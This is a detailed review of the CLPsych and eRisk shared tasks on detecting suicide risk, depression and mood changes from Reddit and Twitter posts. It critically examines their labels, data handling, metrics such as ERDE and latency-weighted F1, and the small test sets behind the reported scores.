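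The data came from *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018). Raters read only a person's SuicideWatch posts and considered the writer's thoughts, feelings, circumstances and any signs of planning. They were told never to lower a rating, so if a person seemed in severe danger in one post and later wrote that the danger had passed, the rating stayed severe. The label records the highest risk a person showed in the forum, which may not be their risk on the day of their last post.

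Four specialists in suicide assessment rated 245 of the users. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), averaged 0.81. The two who had detailed instructions agreed more closely than the two who relied on their training (0.84 against 0.77). Paid online workers also rated users, but their alpha was only 0.55, and they tended to rate the risk much higher than the specialists did. They put 96 of the 245 users at severe risk, but the specialists' consensus rating was severe for only 34 of those 96.

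The organisers nevertheless used the workers' labels for both training and testing, so that the two sets would match and they could make new test data cheaply if they ran the task again. As a result, 42% of the users in the task were labelled as at "severe" risk, compared with 18% of the users whom the experts rated. A system that copied the workers perfectly would rate many people as "severe" whom a specialist would place lower. The workers' labels had a macro F1 of only 0.50 against the experts' consensus.

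The three versions of the task differed in what a system could read:

- In Task A it saw the SuicideWatch posts, usually no more than a few per person. This is like assessing somebody who has already asked for help.
- In Task B it also saw the person's posts elsewhere on Reddit, more than 130 each on average, about anything from accounting to skincare.
- In Task C it saw only the posts outside SuicideWatch and had to pick out people at risk from among the controls. The organisers had in mind somebody who agrees to monitoring, such as a new mother at risk of postnatal depression.

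Extra posts did not help much. The best official score was 0.481 in Task A and 0.457 in Task B, which is unsurprising because the raters had never seen the extra posts. In Task C, the best score fell to 0.268. Systems there had to predict a rating that was based entirely on posts they were not given, so the low score does not prove that everyday posts contain no signs of risk.

The ranking again depended on the choice of measure. The organisers also scored how well systems separated users at moderate or severe risk, who needed urgent attention, from the rest. The Task A winner had an F1 of 0.776 on this measure. Calling everybody urgent would have given 0.780, because 80 of the 125 test users were in those two groups. The best system, at 0.862, came seventh in the official ranking, which used macro F1. Macro F1 gives equal weight to all four risk levels, so the F1 for the low-risk level,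 which had only 13 test users, made up a quarter of each team's score. The first two teams were only 0.004 apart.

Systems often rated moderate-risk users as severe, and they wrongly flagged some people who were asking for advice about a friend or relative. The organisers later reused the Reddit collection for tasks in which systems had to find the passages that support a risk rating.

### A rating is not an attempt

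The 2019 labels record how readers judged someone's suicide risk from their posts, which may not match whether that person later attempts suicide. Someone whom experts rate as severe may get help and never attempt suicide, and the rating could still have been right. Another person may write nothing alarming, get a low rating and attempt suicide a week later.

Zirikly and colleagues cite a review of 70 studies that looked at people who died by suicide and were not in psychiatric treatment. Of those whom a general practitioner had asked about suicidal thoughts, 80% had denied having any. A system trained on ratings can learn only the signs that raters notice, so even one with a high score would probably miss people who conceal their thoughts equally well in writing.

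Experts who agree about the posts could still share the same mistakes, and their profession's record of predicting suicide gives some reason to worry. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues report in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts* that five decades of suicide research produced predictions with AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.58. Zirikly and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on outcomes. They claimed, at a minimum, face validity, meaning that the results look sensible on inspection.

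For some purposes a rating is still the better target. A moderator deciding whom to answer first needs to know who is in distress now, including people who would never attempt suicide. A developer who claims to forecast suicide attempts, however, has to test against actual attempts. These are hard to study because they are rare and because researchers learn of them only when the person or the family reports them, sometimes without a date.

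### Tweets from people who had attempted suicide

The 2021 organisers obtained such reports from OurDataHelps, a website where people, including survivors of suicide attempts and relatives of people who have died, donate social media histories for research. MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues (2021), in *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment*, started with 3,631 donors, of whom 1,613 had attempted suicide. Only 250 of those 1,613 had Twitter data, a date for the attempt, and a known gender and date of birth. Of these, 68 had tweeted in the 30 days before the attempt and 97 in the six months before. The organisers matched each of them with a donor of the same gender who had not attempted suicide and was similar in age and number of tweets, and took both people's tweets from the same dates. Most were women aged 18 to 24.

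Teams had to distinguish people who went on to attempt suicide from a comparison group, once using 30 days of tweets (24 per person on average) and once using six months (102 per person). Neither version tested whether a system could predict how soon an attempt would happen, because the organisers chose each window by counting back from the known date of an attempt. In real use, that date would be unknown, and a system would have to make daily predictions for people who are mostly not approaching an attempt.

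### Bringing researchers to the data

Records like these are difficult to share. The 2016 organisers considered removing identifying details from the forum posts but concluded that this would not work for public text, because anybody could find the original post by putting a sentence into a search engine. Releasing only word-category counts, or replacing each word with a code, would have prevented researchers from reading the posts to find out why a system failed. The organisers relied instead on the forum's anonymity and a ban on trying to identify anyone. In 2019, Zirikly and colleagues replaced names and links with placeholders and required every team to show approval from an ethics board and a plan for protecting the data.

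MacAvaney and colleagues kept the donated tweets in a data enclave, a closed computer system that researchers log in to from outside, run by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Researchers worked on a remote desktop with no internet connection and could not print, or copy and paste to their own machines. Staff reviewed every file that went in or out. The company that held the tweets only had to sign an agreement with NORC, which then dealt with the teams.

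Working in the enclave slowed the teams down. Five of the 21 teams that signed up submitted results. The organisers had installed more than 4,000 software packages beforehand, but teams still waited for accounts and for permission to bring in their own code. Teams outside the United States waited longer because support ran on American hours. The organisers suggested that a short competition may not suit an enclave, and that letting teams join gradually over a longer period would avoid the queues. They gave the 2021 teams several more months of access.

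### What can 22 people settle?

The 2021 test sets contained 22 people for the 30-day task and 30 for the six-month task, half of whom had attempted suicide. These groups are small enough that the number of people classified correctly can be worked out from the scores. In the 30-day task, the winning system found nine of the 11 people with attempts and wrongly flagged six of the 11 controls. The organisers' baseline found seven and wrongly flagged four. Each system classified 14 of the 22 people correctly, but the winner had the higher F1, 0.692 against 0.636, because F1 ignores correctly cleared controls. Flagging all 22 people would have scored 0.667, better than the baseline and every submission except the winner.

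The AUCs are also consistent with random guessing. A detector that guesses at random on 11 people and 11 controls will usually have an AUC between about 0.25 and 0.75. The 15 submissions to the 30-day task had AUCs from 0.264 to 0.740.

The six-month result is more promising. The best system found 11 of 15 people with attempts and wrongly flagged one control, while the baseline found 11 and wrongly flagged five. Gamoran, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Using Psychologically-Informed Priors for Suicide Prediction in the CLPsych 2021 Shared Task*. They based its initial expectations on earlier research about language and depression, then adjusted them using the small training set. This lowered accuracy on the training data but kept the model from fitting chance patterns in that data. The method suits the problem, but the evidence for it is only four fewer false alarms.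 The system's AUC of 0.844 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.99, and the baseline's 0.764 lies well inside it.

The two rankings also differ. The winner at 30 days and the winner at six months each scored below the baseline on the other task. MacAvaney and colleagues suggested that judging tweets one by one works better over a short period and word lists over a long one. That may be so, but chance could produce the same pattern. Their conclusion also overstates the best F1 as 0.823. In their results table, that figure is another team's F2, a version of the score that puts more weight on finding cases. That team's system found 13 of the 14 people who had attempted suicide but wrongly flagged 10 of the 14 controls.

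An earlier study by Coppersmith's group had reported much higher AUCs, 0.89 with 30 days of tweets and 0.93 with six months. Its 418 people with suicide attempts included users who had publicly stated an attempt, a kind of proxy label that Ernala and colleagues had found unreliable for schizophrenia. To measure an AUC near 0.80 to within 0.05 either way, a test set needs roughly 150 people with attempts and as many controls. The whole 2021 collection, including training data, had 97 people with attempts.

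## Can systems follow changes in a person's state over time?

Systems can follow some changes in a person's state, but not reliably. They find gradual changes in mood much more easily than sudden ones, and the newest tests cover only ten people. Since 2022 the CLPsych organisers have moved away from giving each person a single label, such as "depression" or "severe risk". In 2022, 2025 and 2026 they gave teams timelines, each a chronological series of one person's posts. In 2024 they asked teams to find the passages that support a risk rating.

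### Switches and escalations

In *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text*, Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier work assessed either single posts or a batch of posts, so it could not track how a person was doing over time or show when someone might intervene. They proposed the task of finding moments of change and annotated 500 timelines containing 18,700 posts. CLPsych adopted the task the same year.

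A moment of change is either a switch, where mood shifts suddenly from positive to negative or the reverse, or an escalation, where it moves gradually towards very negative or very positive. Ana's posts show a switch if she writes happily about a holiday on Monday and says on Tuesday that nothing is worth doing, and an escalation if they go from tired to discouraged to desperate over a fortnight. Systems had to label every post as part of a switch, part of an escalation or neither.

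For the CLPsych 2022 shared task, Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues assembled 256 Reddit timelines from 186 people, most of them about two months long (*Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*, 2022). To find the largest group of timelines, they searched the histories of 83,000 people who had posted at least ten times in mental health forums. Only 1,114 two-month periods met their criteria of 10 to 125 posts, with 17% to 82% of those posts in the mental health forums. The timelines therefore come from people who write often, and often about their mental health, and leave out anyone who goes quiet when unwell.

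Four annotators read each timeline and marked the posts that belonged to each change. Three or more agreed on only 26% of the posts that at least one of them had placed in a switch, and on 31% of those placed in an escalation. The organisers settled ties in favour of the rarer label, so two votes out of four could make a post part of a switch.

### Scoring a stretch of posts

An ordinary F1 score treats every post separately. If the annotators place a switch at post 12 and a system places it at post 13, this counts as one miss and one false alarm, although the difference would hardly matter to a clinician. The organisers therefore added two measures that account for order. One counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a set number of posts of a true one. The other, coverage, measures how well the predicted stretches of posts overlap the true ones.

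Suppose that the annotators mark an escalation from post 4 to post 8, and a system marks posts 6 to 9. They share three posts out of the six that either of them marked, so the overlap is 0.5. Coverage takes the best overlap for each true stretch *R* with any predicted stretch *R′*, and gives longer stretches more weight:

$$C = \frac{1}{\sum_R |R|}\sum_R |R| \cdot \max_{R'} \frac{|R \cap R'|}{|R \cup R'|}$$

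If the system also missed a second escalation of three posts, its coverage would be (5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 8, or 0.31. The organisers also calculated coverage starting from the predicted stretches, which lowers the score of a system that marks changes where there are none.

### What the 2022 systems could find

The best system had a macro F1 of 0.649, compared with 0.492 for a regression on word counts and 0.280 for labeling every post "no change". It did far better on escalations (F1 of 0.662) than on switches (0.376). Its precision and recall imply that it found about 25 of the 83 posts in switches and wrongly labeled about 25 other posts as switches.

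The top two systems both used the order of the posts. The runner-up measured how far the emotions in each post differed from a model's predictions and from the emotions in the previous post. The winner used a neural network that reads a timeline in both directions, so its label for each post could draw on what the person wrote later. The annotators could also see the whole timeline. A program that monitored someone from day to day would not have the later posts, and would probably do worse.

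The organisers also tested a network trained on the earlier 500 timelines from TalkLife, a peer-support platform. On Reddit it scored only 0.380, below the word counts. Posting habits may be part of the reason. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) reports a median gap between posts of under an hour on TalkLife and nearly 23 hours on Reddit, so a "sudden" change from one post to the next describes different events on the two platforms.

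In a second subtask, teams predicted suicide risk and could use the moments of change to help. The best macro F1 was 0.465, compared with 0.295 for word counts. Tsakalidis and colleagues saw a link between the subtasks because the two best systems used information about mood changes. However, two teams also submitted versions that used their predicted changes, and neither team's results improved. The test covered 32 people, three of them at low risk. The four clinical psychologists who assigned the risk levels also agreed with each other much less than the specialists who rated Reddit users for the 2019 data (alpha 0.43 against 0.81).

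### Finding the evidence for a rating

In the 2024 task, described in *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024), teams were given 162 SuicideWatch posts by 125 people, along with the risk level that specialists had assigned to each person. Systems had to highlight the phrases that supported the level and then summarise the evidence. The teams used large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, in open versions that anybody can download and run. The teams also received one worked example and a list of things to consider, such as emotions, thoughts about suicide and support from other people.

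Two graduate students in clinical psychology had highlighted the same posts. To compare their passages with a system's, the organisers used BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, so a paraphrase also gets credit. For each expert passage *e*, the organisers took the system's best-matching passage *h*, and averaged over the set *E* of expert passages:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \max_{h}\ \text{BERTScore}(e, h)$$

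Fourteen of the 15 teams had a recall of at least 0.85, and the best had 0.944. But a system could get close to 1 by highlighting everything, so the organisers also reported a weighted recall, which they reduced in proportion when a system marked more text than the experts. The winner's weighted recall was 0.489, which suggests that it highlighted about twice as much text as the experts. The team in twelfth place had the best weighted recall, 0.784.

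For the summaries, the organisers used a second language model to estimate the probability that one sentence contradicts another. Consistency is 1 minus the average probability over all pairs of system and expert sentences. The best system scored 0.979 and the worst 0.873. Averaging makes high scores easy to get. A system sentence that flatly contradicts one of ten expert sentences and is compatible with the other nine still scores 0.9. The organisers' second score, for contradiction, uses the highest probability for each system sentence, so it would catch this error.

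Systems did less well on people at lower risk, producing summaries that were less consistent with the experts'. The task gave systems each person's risk level before they looked for evidence, so it didn't test whether they would detect a wrong rating or simply find support for it.

### The MIND scheme

The 2025 organisers used MIND (Multimodal Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Dynamics) to describe a person's state in more detail than "better" or "worse". MIND is a coding scheme by the psychologist Dana Atzil-Slonim that draws on several schools of psychotherapy. In MIND, experience consists of self-states that come and go. A self-state is a dominant mode of experience at one time, made up of affect, behaviour, cognition and desire (ABCD). Adaptive self-states help people meet needs such as closeness to others, autonomy and competence, while maladaptive ones make those needs harder to meet.

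The scheme separates behaviour and cognition directed at oneself from behaviour and cognition directed at other people, which makes six elements, each with its own sub-elements. Take an invented post by Ana: "Skipped dinner at Mum's again, I'm useless company. She rang anyway and we laughed about the cat for an hour." An annotator might code it like this:

| Ana's words | Element | Sub-element | Self-state |
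|---|---|---|---|
| "Skipped dinner at Mum's again" | Behaviour towards others | Fight or flight | Maladaptive |
| "I'm useless company" | Cognition about the self | Self-criticism | Maladaptive |
| "She rang anyway" | Cognition about others | Seeing the other person as close | Adaptive |
| "we laughed about the cat for an hour" | Affect | Content, happy | Adaptive |

The annotator would then decide which self-state dominates and rate Ana's well-being from 1 to 10, using descriptions adapted from the Global Assessment of Functioning, an older clinical scale. A 7, for mild symptoms in someone who generally functions well, would be reasonable. A classifier that had to label the post "depressed" or "not depressed" would lose half of this information with either label.

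Tseriotou and colleagues set four subtasks:

- **Evidence.** Systems extracted the passages that show each self-state. The main score was recall, as in 2024, because the organisers thought that missing evidence was worse than offering too much.
- **Well-being.** Systems predicted the 1-to-10 score for each post. The organisers squared each error and took the average, so being wrong by four points costs sixteen times as much as being wrong by one.
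- **Post summaries.** Systems described how the self-states in a post interact and which one dominates. The organisers scored consistency with the experts' summaries.
- **Timeline summaries.** Systems described how the self-states changed across all of a person's posts. The scoring was the same.

### Better than the annotators?

The organisers took 40 Reddit timelines from the 2022 data and cut the long ones to 10 to 12 posts, because MIND coding is slow. Teams trained their systems on 30 timelines (343 posts) and tested them on the other 10 (94 posts). Two master's students in clinical psychology did the coding. As a check, both coded the same 23 posts, and their well-being scores correlated at 0.79.

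A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one example in its instructions had the best recall for evidence, at 0.64. A smaller Llama model with no examples reached 0.50. These figures are lower than in 2024 partly because the 2025 organisers rescaled BERTScore so that unrelated text scores about zero. For well-being, the lowest average squared error was 1.92, compared with 7.30 for always guessing 7, the most common score in the training data.

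That baseline is easy to beat because 7 is very far from the scores of people in serious difficulty. Judging from the published errors for each band of scores, the best constant guess would have had an error of around 5. A language model that the organisers fine-tuned (trained further) on the task data had an error of 2.90. The winner's error was largest on the posts with the lowest well-being, at 3.04. Another team had an error of only 1.41 on those posts, although its overall error was 2.26. That team's system looks better for finding people who are doing badly.

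The two students' scores for the same post differed by an average squared error of 2.91, and their recall of each other's evidence was 0.47. The best systems beat the annotators on both measures, but the well-being result is less impressive than it sounds because the 2.91 includes both students' errors. If each student's score is the right answer plus an independent error of the same typical size, each student accounts for half of the 2.91, so a program that always gave the right answer would still score about 1.46 against either of them. The winner's 1.92 is close to that limit, so these labels leave little room to measure further improvement. The comparison is rough, since it rests on 23 posts.

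Thirteen of the 14 teams found maladaptive evidence more easily than adaptive evidence. The best recall was 0.71 for maladaptive passages and 0.59 for adaptive ones. Summaries were also better for posts with more maladaptive evidence, but not for posts with more adaptive evidence. Tseriotou and colleagues suggest that signs of coping are subtler than signs of distress, and that language models, especially small ones, miss them. The labels may be part of the problem, because the students also agreed less on adaptive passages. But one of the organisers' baselines, a fine-tuned model, scored higher on adaptive passages (0.47) than on maladaptive ones (0.34).

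Although the well-being subtask used timelines, it tested the scoring of single posts more than the tracking of change. The score rarely changed. One of the organisers' baselines, which read the four preceding posts, did much worse than another that read only the post in question (4.56 against 2.90), although the two were different kinds of network. Teams that tried to use time in their predictions also did relatively poorly.

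### The 2026 task

The newest task combines the earlier ones. Systems first identify the self-states in each post, then find switches and escalations, then summarise each change and look for patterns that recur across people (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). The call for participation (CLPsych, 2026) describes this as imitating the steps of a human annotator. Each step can use the output of the one before, so early mistakes can carry over.

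Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, had the best score for naming sub-elements, with a macro F1 of 0.442 against a baseline of 0.247. They took a majority vote over seven sets of predictions from three open language models. The models tended to predict too many sub-elements, with one run predicting 555 on posts where the annotators had marked 292. Scarce training data also made the task harder. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, found that several sub-elements had only one training example and some had none.

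For moments of change, the CUNY team came fourth with a score of 0.572, the same as an official baseline called TempoFormer, a network that takes account of the time between posts. The team trained separate classifiers for switches and escalations on the self-states it had already predicted. In its last version, it gave the escalation classifier posts written after the one being labelled, among other changes, and the F1 for escalations rose from 0.585 to 0.714. As in 2022, some of the performance may depend on having access to later posts.

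Switches were again the harder target, and they now had a stricter definition. Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026), in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*, explain that a post counts as a switch if its well-being score differs from the previous post's by more than 2. This makes the label less subjective but passes on any noise in the scores. In 2025 the two students' scores for the same post typically differed by about 1.7 points, so some switches could be artefacts of scoring. (A student who scored every post too high would do no harm, because the differences would stay the same.)

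Zhyrko, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *DreamerNLplus*, tested a language model and a conventional classifier. The language model had a recall of 0.762 on switches but a precision of 0.302. The classifier had a recall of 0.238 and a precision of 0.455. Those figures fit a test set with 21 switches, in which the language model would have found 16 with 37 false alarms, and the classifier would have found five with six false alarms. A service that had to follow up each alert would struggle to handle the language model's false alarms, while the classifier would miss most of the switches.

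Human judges scored the search for recurring patterns. They rated how well the cited timelines supported a proposed pattern (fit), how often the pattern recurred, and how specific it was. The overall score was

$$\text{Score} = 0.5 \times \text{Fit} + 0.5 \times \frac{2 \times \text{Recurrence} \times \text{Specificity}}{\text{Recurrence} + \text{Specificity}}$$

so a vague pattern that fits everybody gains little. The CUNY team scored zero for fit, zero for recurrence and 0.25 for specificity, which makes zero overall. Hwang and colleagues scored 0.73 for patterns of improvement and 0.23 for patterns of deterioration with one method. The DreamerNLplus team came first for improvement and third for deterioration. The CUNY researchers could not tell what had gone wrong, because the judges had no reference answers to release.

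### What the scores miss in a summary

Consistency measures whether a summary contradicts the expert's, not whether it covers enough. "This person writes about their life and how they feel" would score high because it contradicts almost nothing, but it would be of little use to a clinician. In 2025 the best timeline summaries, written by a three-billion-parameter model given a plain instruction, scored 0.95 for consistency, and the better of the two baselines scored 0.94.

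For 2026 the organisers added two measures of content. ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the expert's wording appears in the same order in the system's summary, and BERTScore recall measures how much of the expert's meaning appears there. Systems could then do better on one measure and worse on another. Zhyrko and colleagues submitted summaries that a program wrote by filling in a fixed template, without a language model. Among the entries they compared, these summaries had the best contradiction score but the worst overall ranking, because they shared little wording with the experts' summaries. Hwang and colleagues' fine-tuned model shared more words with the experts' summaries than the baseline did (0.290 against 0.255) but was less consistent with them (0.669 against 0.763).

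A summary can do well on all four measures and still get something important wrong, such as the order of events. Suppose the expert writes that Ana's mood improved after she started talking to her mother, and the system writes that she started talking to her mother after her mood improved. Nearly all the words match, and the two sentences may not strictly contradict each other, but a therapist would draw different conclusions from them. Buyanov and colleagues, who had some of the best consistency and contradiction scores, warn that language models may still leave out important evidence or add plausible statements that the posts don't support.

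### What can ten people establish?

The table sets the best scores beside those of simpler methods. For moments of change in 2026 it gives the CUNY team's fourth-place score.

| Task | People in the test | Measure | Score | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, moments of change | 36 | Macro F1 | 0.649 | 0.492 |
| 2022, suicide risk | 32 | Macro F1 | 0.465 | 0.295 |
| 2024, evidence | 125 | Recall | 0.944 | none |
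| 2024, summaries | 125 | Consistency | 0.979 | none |
| 2025, evidence | 10 | Recall | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 2025, well-being | 10 | Squared error (lower is better) | 1.92 | 2.90 |
| 2025, post summaries | 10 | Consistency | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2025, timeline summaries | 10 | Consistency | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 2026, sub-elements | 10 | Macro F1 | 0.442 | 0.247 |
| 2026, moments of change | 10 | Macro F1 | 0.572 | 0.572 |

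The 94 posts in the 2025 test came from ten people. They contain much less information than posts from 94 different people would, because each person's style and troubles run through everything they write. If a system's score varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over ten people would be uncertain by about 0.11 either way. The gap between 0.442 and 0.247 is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference between the methods. The gap between the CUNY team's 0.572 and the 0.55 that Hwang and colleagues scored for moments of change is too small to mean much.

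The larger worry is that so small a test can miss rare failures. If a system fails badly on one person in ten, a test of ten people will include no such person about 35% of the time. Ten people are also too few to compare men with women, or depression with bipolar disorder, and everyone in the test had chosen to write in English on mental health forums. The organisers accepted a small test because coding took so much clinical labour that annotating whole timelines proved impractical.

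### Why the organisers barred commercial models

In 2021 and 2022, teams worked on the data inside a closed system. A week before the 2022 deadline, a technical fault stopped several teams from running their code, and the organisers released the data outside the system for the last few days. From 2024 onwards, teams could download the data after signing an agreement.

The newer agreements forbid sending any of the data to an outside company's language model. Although the posts are public, the labels are private. They include risk ratings and judgements about a person's self-states, which are new and sensitive information, and a prompt containing them would leave a copy on the company's servers. Chim and colleagues gave protecting these ratings as their reason.

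Because of the ban, teams had to use models they could run themselves, often small ones. In 2024 just over half of the submissions used models with seven billion parameters or fewer, and some teams compressed their models to run on ordinary computers. The scores therefore reflect what a research group could do on its own machines, and larger commercial models might do better. The restricted test is arguably more relevant to hospitals that are also barred from sending patients' words to a technology company.

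### Would a summary help a clinician more than a label?

The organisers changed direction because, they argue, a label doesn't tell a clinician what to do. If a program flags Ana as high risk, somebody still has to read her posts to find out why. Chim and colleagues argue that knowing which passages led to the flag would make it easier to assess her and decide how to help. Tseriotou and colleagues add that therapists also need to know a patient's strengths. A therapist could build on a record showing that Ana does better after contact with her mother, but not on a depression score of 14. The organisers of a separate contest, IEEE BigData (2026), have made a similar change and now ask for protective factors and key phrases as well as a suicide-risk level.

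The argument is reasonable, but the four tasks did not test it. They measured how closely a system's output resembled an annotator's, and no clinician used the output to make a decision. The organisers say that the extracted passages do not explain why somebody is at risk, and that a human expert should review them. That review reduces the time saved, which is much of the systems' appeal. A clinician could read a timeline from the 2025 test, at roughly 1,000 words, in about five minutes. Summaries would save more time on months or years of posts, but the teams have not yet had to summarise timelines that long. A fairer test would give clinicians the same long timelines with and without a summary, and compare how long they took and how often they missed something.

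## How does the eRisk evaluation score early detection and single symptoms?

Systems that read a CLPsych timeline can use what a person wrote later to judge an earlier post. eRisk, the field's other long-running evaluation, prevents this by releasing each Reddit user's posts in order. After each release, a system either raises an alert about that person, which is final, or waits for more posts.

eRisk has run every year since 2017 at CLEF, the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that it began with depression and later added anorexia, self-harm and pathological gambling. In 2025, 128 teams registered and 25 submitted results. The depressed users in the detection tasks are people who had said they were diagnosed, so these labels share the weaknesses of other proxy labels.

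### What a late alert costs

The original measure is the early risk detection error (ERDE), which David Losada and Fabio Crestani proposed in 2016. It assigns a cost to each user and averages the costs, so lower is better:

$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} c & \text{for a false alarm} \\ 1 & \text{for a missed case} \\ 1 - \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{k-o}} & \text{for a correct alert after } k \text{ posts} \\ 0 & \text{for an unaffected user with no alert} \end{cases}$$

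The parameter *o* works as a deadline, which the organisers set at 5 posts for one version of the score (ERDE5) and 50 for another (ERDE50). *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) explains that in 2017 the organisers set *c* to the share of test users who were depressed, 52 out of 401, or about 0.13.

Suppose a system correctly raises an alert about Ana, and *o* is 50. After 40 posts, the penalty is 1 − 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.00005. After 60 posts, it is 1 − 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or 0.99995, about the same as for never noticing her. Nearly all of the rise comes between posts 47 and 53.

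Critics of ERDE object mainly to this jump. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) explains that the jump reflects the serious consequences late detection can have, but finding somebody late is still better than not finding them. The formula also gives developers a reason to stop raising alerts once the deadline has passed, because a correct alert then no longer lowers the error and a wrong one adds 0.13.

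Before the deadline, by contrast, the scoring encourages flagging. The penalty for a miss is nearly eight times the penalty for a false alarm, so a system lowers its expected penalty by flagging anyone whose probability of depression is above 0.13/1.13, or about 11%. In the 2017 test 13% of the users were depressed, so a system with no information about individual users would have done best to flag everyone immediately, for an average penalty of 0.113, against 0.130 for flagging nobody.

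Very different systems can therefore get the same ERDE. Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel (2025), in *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025*, called their system "overdiagnosing". It found 97% of the depressed users, but its precision of 0.17 implies that it also flagged roughly 480 of the 807 control users. An entry from the Polytechnic University of Valencia had the same ERDE50 of 0.07, but it found only 47% of the depressed users and wrongly flagged about ten people.

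The organisers made things worse in the first two years by releasing the data in ten weekly chunks, each with a tenth of every user's posts. If Ana had written 800 posts, the first chunk would have contained 80 of them, and even an immediate alert would have missed the 50-post deadline. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) shows that a system could have flagged only the 18 depressed users with fewer than ten posts per chunk, ignored the other 34, and still scored an ERDE50 of 0.085.

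### The reply: latency-weighted F1

Since 2019 the organisers have released posts one at a time and have also reported latency-weighted F1, which Farig Sadeque and colleagues proposed. It starts from the ordinary F1 for the depressed group and reduces it according to how long the system took. The penalty for a correct alert after *k* posts is

$$\text{penalty}(k) = -1 + \frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.0078\,(k-1)}}$$

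The organisers multiply F1 by a factor they call speed, which is 1 minus the median penalty over all correct alerts. They chose the constant 0.0078 so that the penalty reaches one half at the median number of posts per user in the 2017 collection, about 142.

| Posts read before a correct alert | ERDE50 cost | Latency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
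| 60 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 142 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The penalty now grows smoothly, and a system that finds every depressed user at the first post, with no false alarms, scores exactly 1. The organisers also considered measuring delay as a percentage of the person's posts, but rejected this because nobody knows in advance how many posts a person will write.

Latency-weighted F1 measures speed by the median delay, so it ignores how late the slowest alerts are. A system that finds three people after 5, 8 and 400 posts gets the same speed factor as one that finds them after 5, 8 and 9. The speed factor also no longer separates the teams much. In 2025 it was 0.91 or higher for 49 of the 50 entries, so their final scores were close to plain F1.

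### Early in the record or early in the illness?

In 2025 the organisers began to release whole Reddit discussions, including other people's comments, because a reply can be more informative in context. For example, "Same as always" tells you more if you know it answers a question about how someone is coping. The test set had 102 depressed users and 807 control users. The best entry, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, had an F1 of 0.85 and typically raised its alerts after eight discussions. Its precision and recall imply that it found about 96 of the 102 depressed users, with about 29 false alarms.

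It is less clear that the surrounding conversation helped. The 2025 training data contained only isolated posts, so the Harbin team had a language model invent replies to them. The second-best team, from Valencia, came within 0.06 of the winner with a linear classifier on weighted word counts. In 2026 teams could train on real discussions. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, compared two versions of a system on the 523 test users. Adding other people's posts raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80 and left recall almost unchanged (0.65 against 0.66), but in cross-validation on the 2025 data the added posts had made ERDE50 slightly worse. The best team in 2026 had an F1 of 0.83 and took a median of nine discussions to raise an alert.

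eRisk counts discussions from the start of a person's record, which may be far from the start of the illness, so an alert after eight or nine discussions is not necessarily early in the illness. In the 2025 data, the average depressed user took part in 398 discussions over more than four and a half years, so eight discussions would cover roughly the first month. If a user fell ill in the third year, an alert in the first month would count as a fast success, although there was no episode to detect yet.

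The rankings raise the same doubt. Besides raising alerts, systems score every user's risk after each release, and the organisers check who ranks highest. After one discussion, four of the 12 teams had only depressed users in their top ten, where chance would have produced about one. These users may have written openly about their troubles from the beginning, but the groups also differ in ways that have little to do with symptoms. Depressed users' discussions had more comments on average (65 against 45), and Chiu found that these users had written about 2.6 times as much text as control users at every stage. Chiu's classifier used the word count as a feature, and a detector that relied on it would miss depressed people who write little.

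Every version of Chiu's system still gave nine control users in the validation data a probability of depression above 0.97. These users wrote with sympathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes, so some of them may have been recovered patients whom the collection counts as healthy. Three depressed users never scored above 0.30, even after hundreds of discussions.

### Filling in a questionnaire from posts

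From 2019 to 2021, eRisk also had systems read a user's posts and fill in the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) as that user would. The questionnaire has 21 items, such as sadness, guilt and loss of energy, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 63. The organisers compared the systems' answers with the users' own, which are better labels than a stated diagnosis.

One of the measures, which the organisers still use, is the closeness of the two totals:

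$$\text{closeness} = \frac{63 - |\text{true total} - \text{predicted total}|}{63}$$

A prediction of 9 for someone who scored 5 gets 0.94. Scores on this scale tend to be high because hardly any prediction is off by close to 63 points. Predicting 20 for each of three people whose true totals are 6, 20 and 35 would give an average of 0.85 without using any of their posts.

Inferring answers to single questionnaire items from posts is difficult partly because one sentence can show several symptoms. Researchers later labelled sentences from the 2019 collection by symptom. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026) counts 550 sentences in this data set that show at least one symptom, including 151 that show more than one. The files don't link sentences to users, so nobody can use them to check whether a sentence about sleep matches its writer's answer to the sleep question.

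### Ranking sentences by symptom

In 2023 the organisers replaced the questionnaire with a search task. For each of the 21 symptoms, a system had to find the most relevant sentences in a collection and rank them. The 2025 collection held 17.5 million sentences by 9,000 Reddit users, and a system could return up to 1,000 sentences for each symptom.

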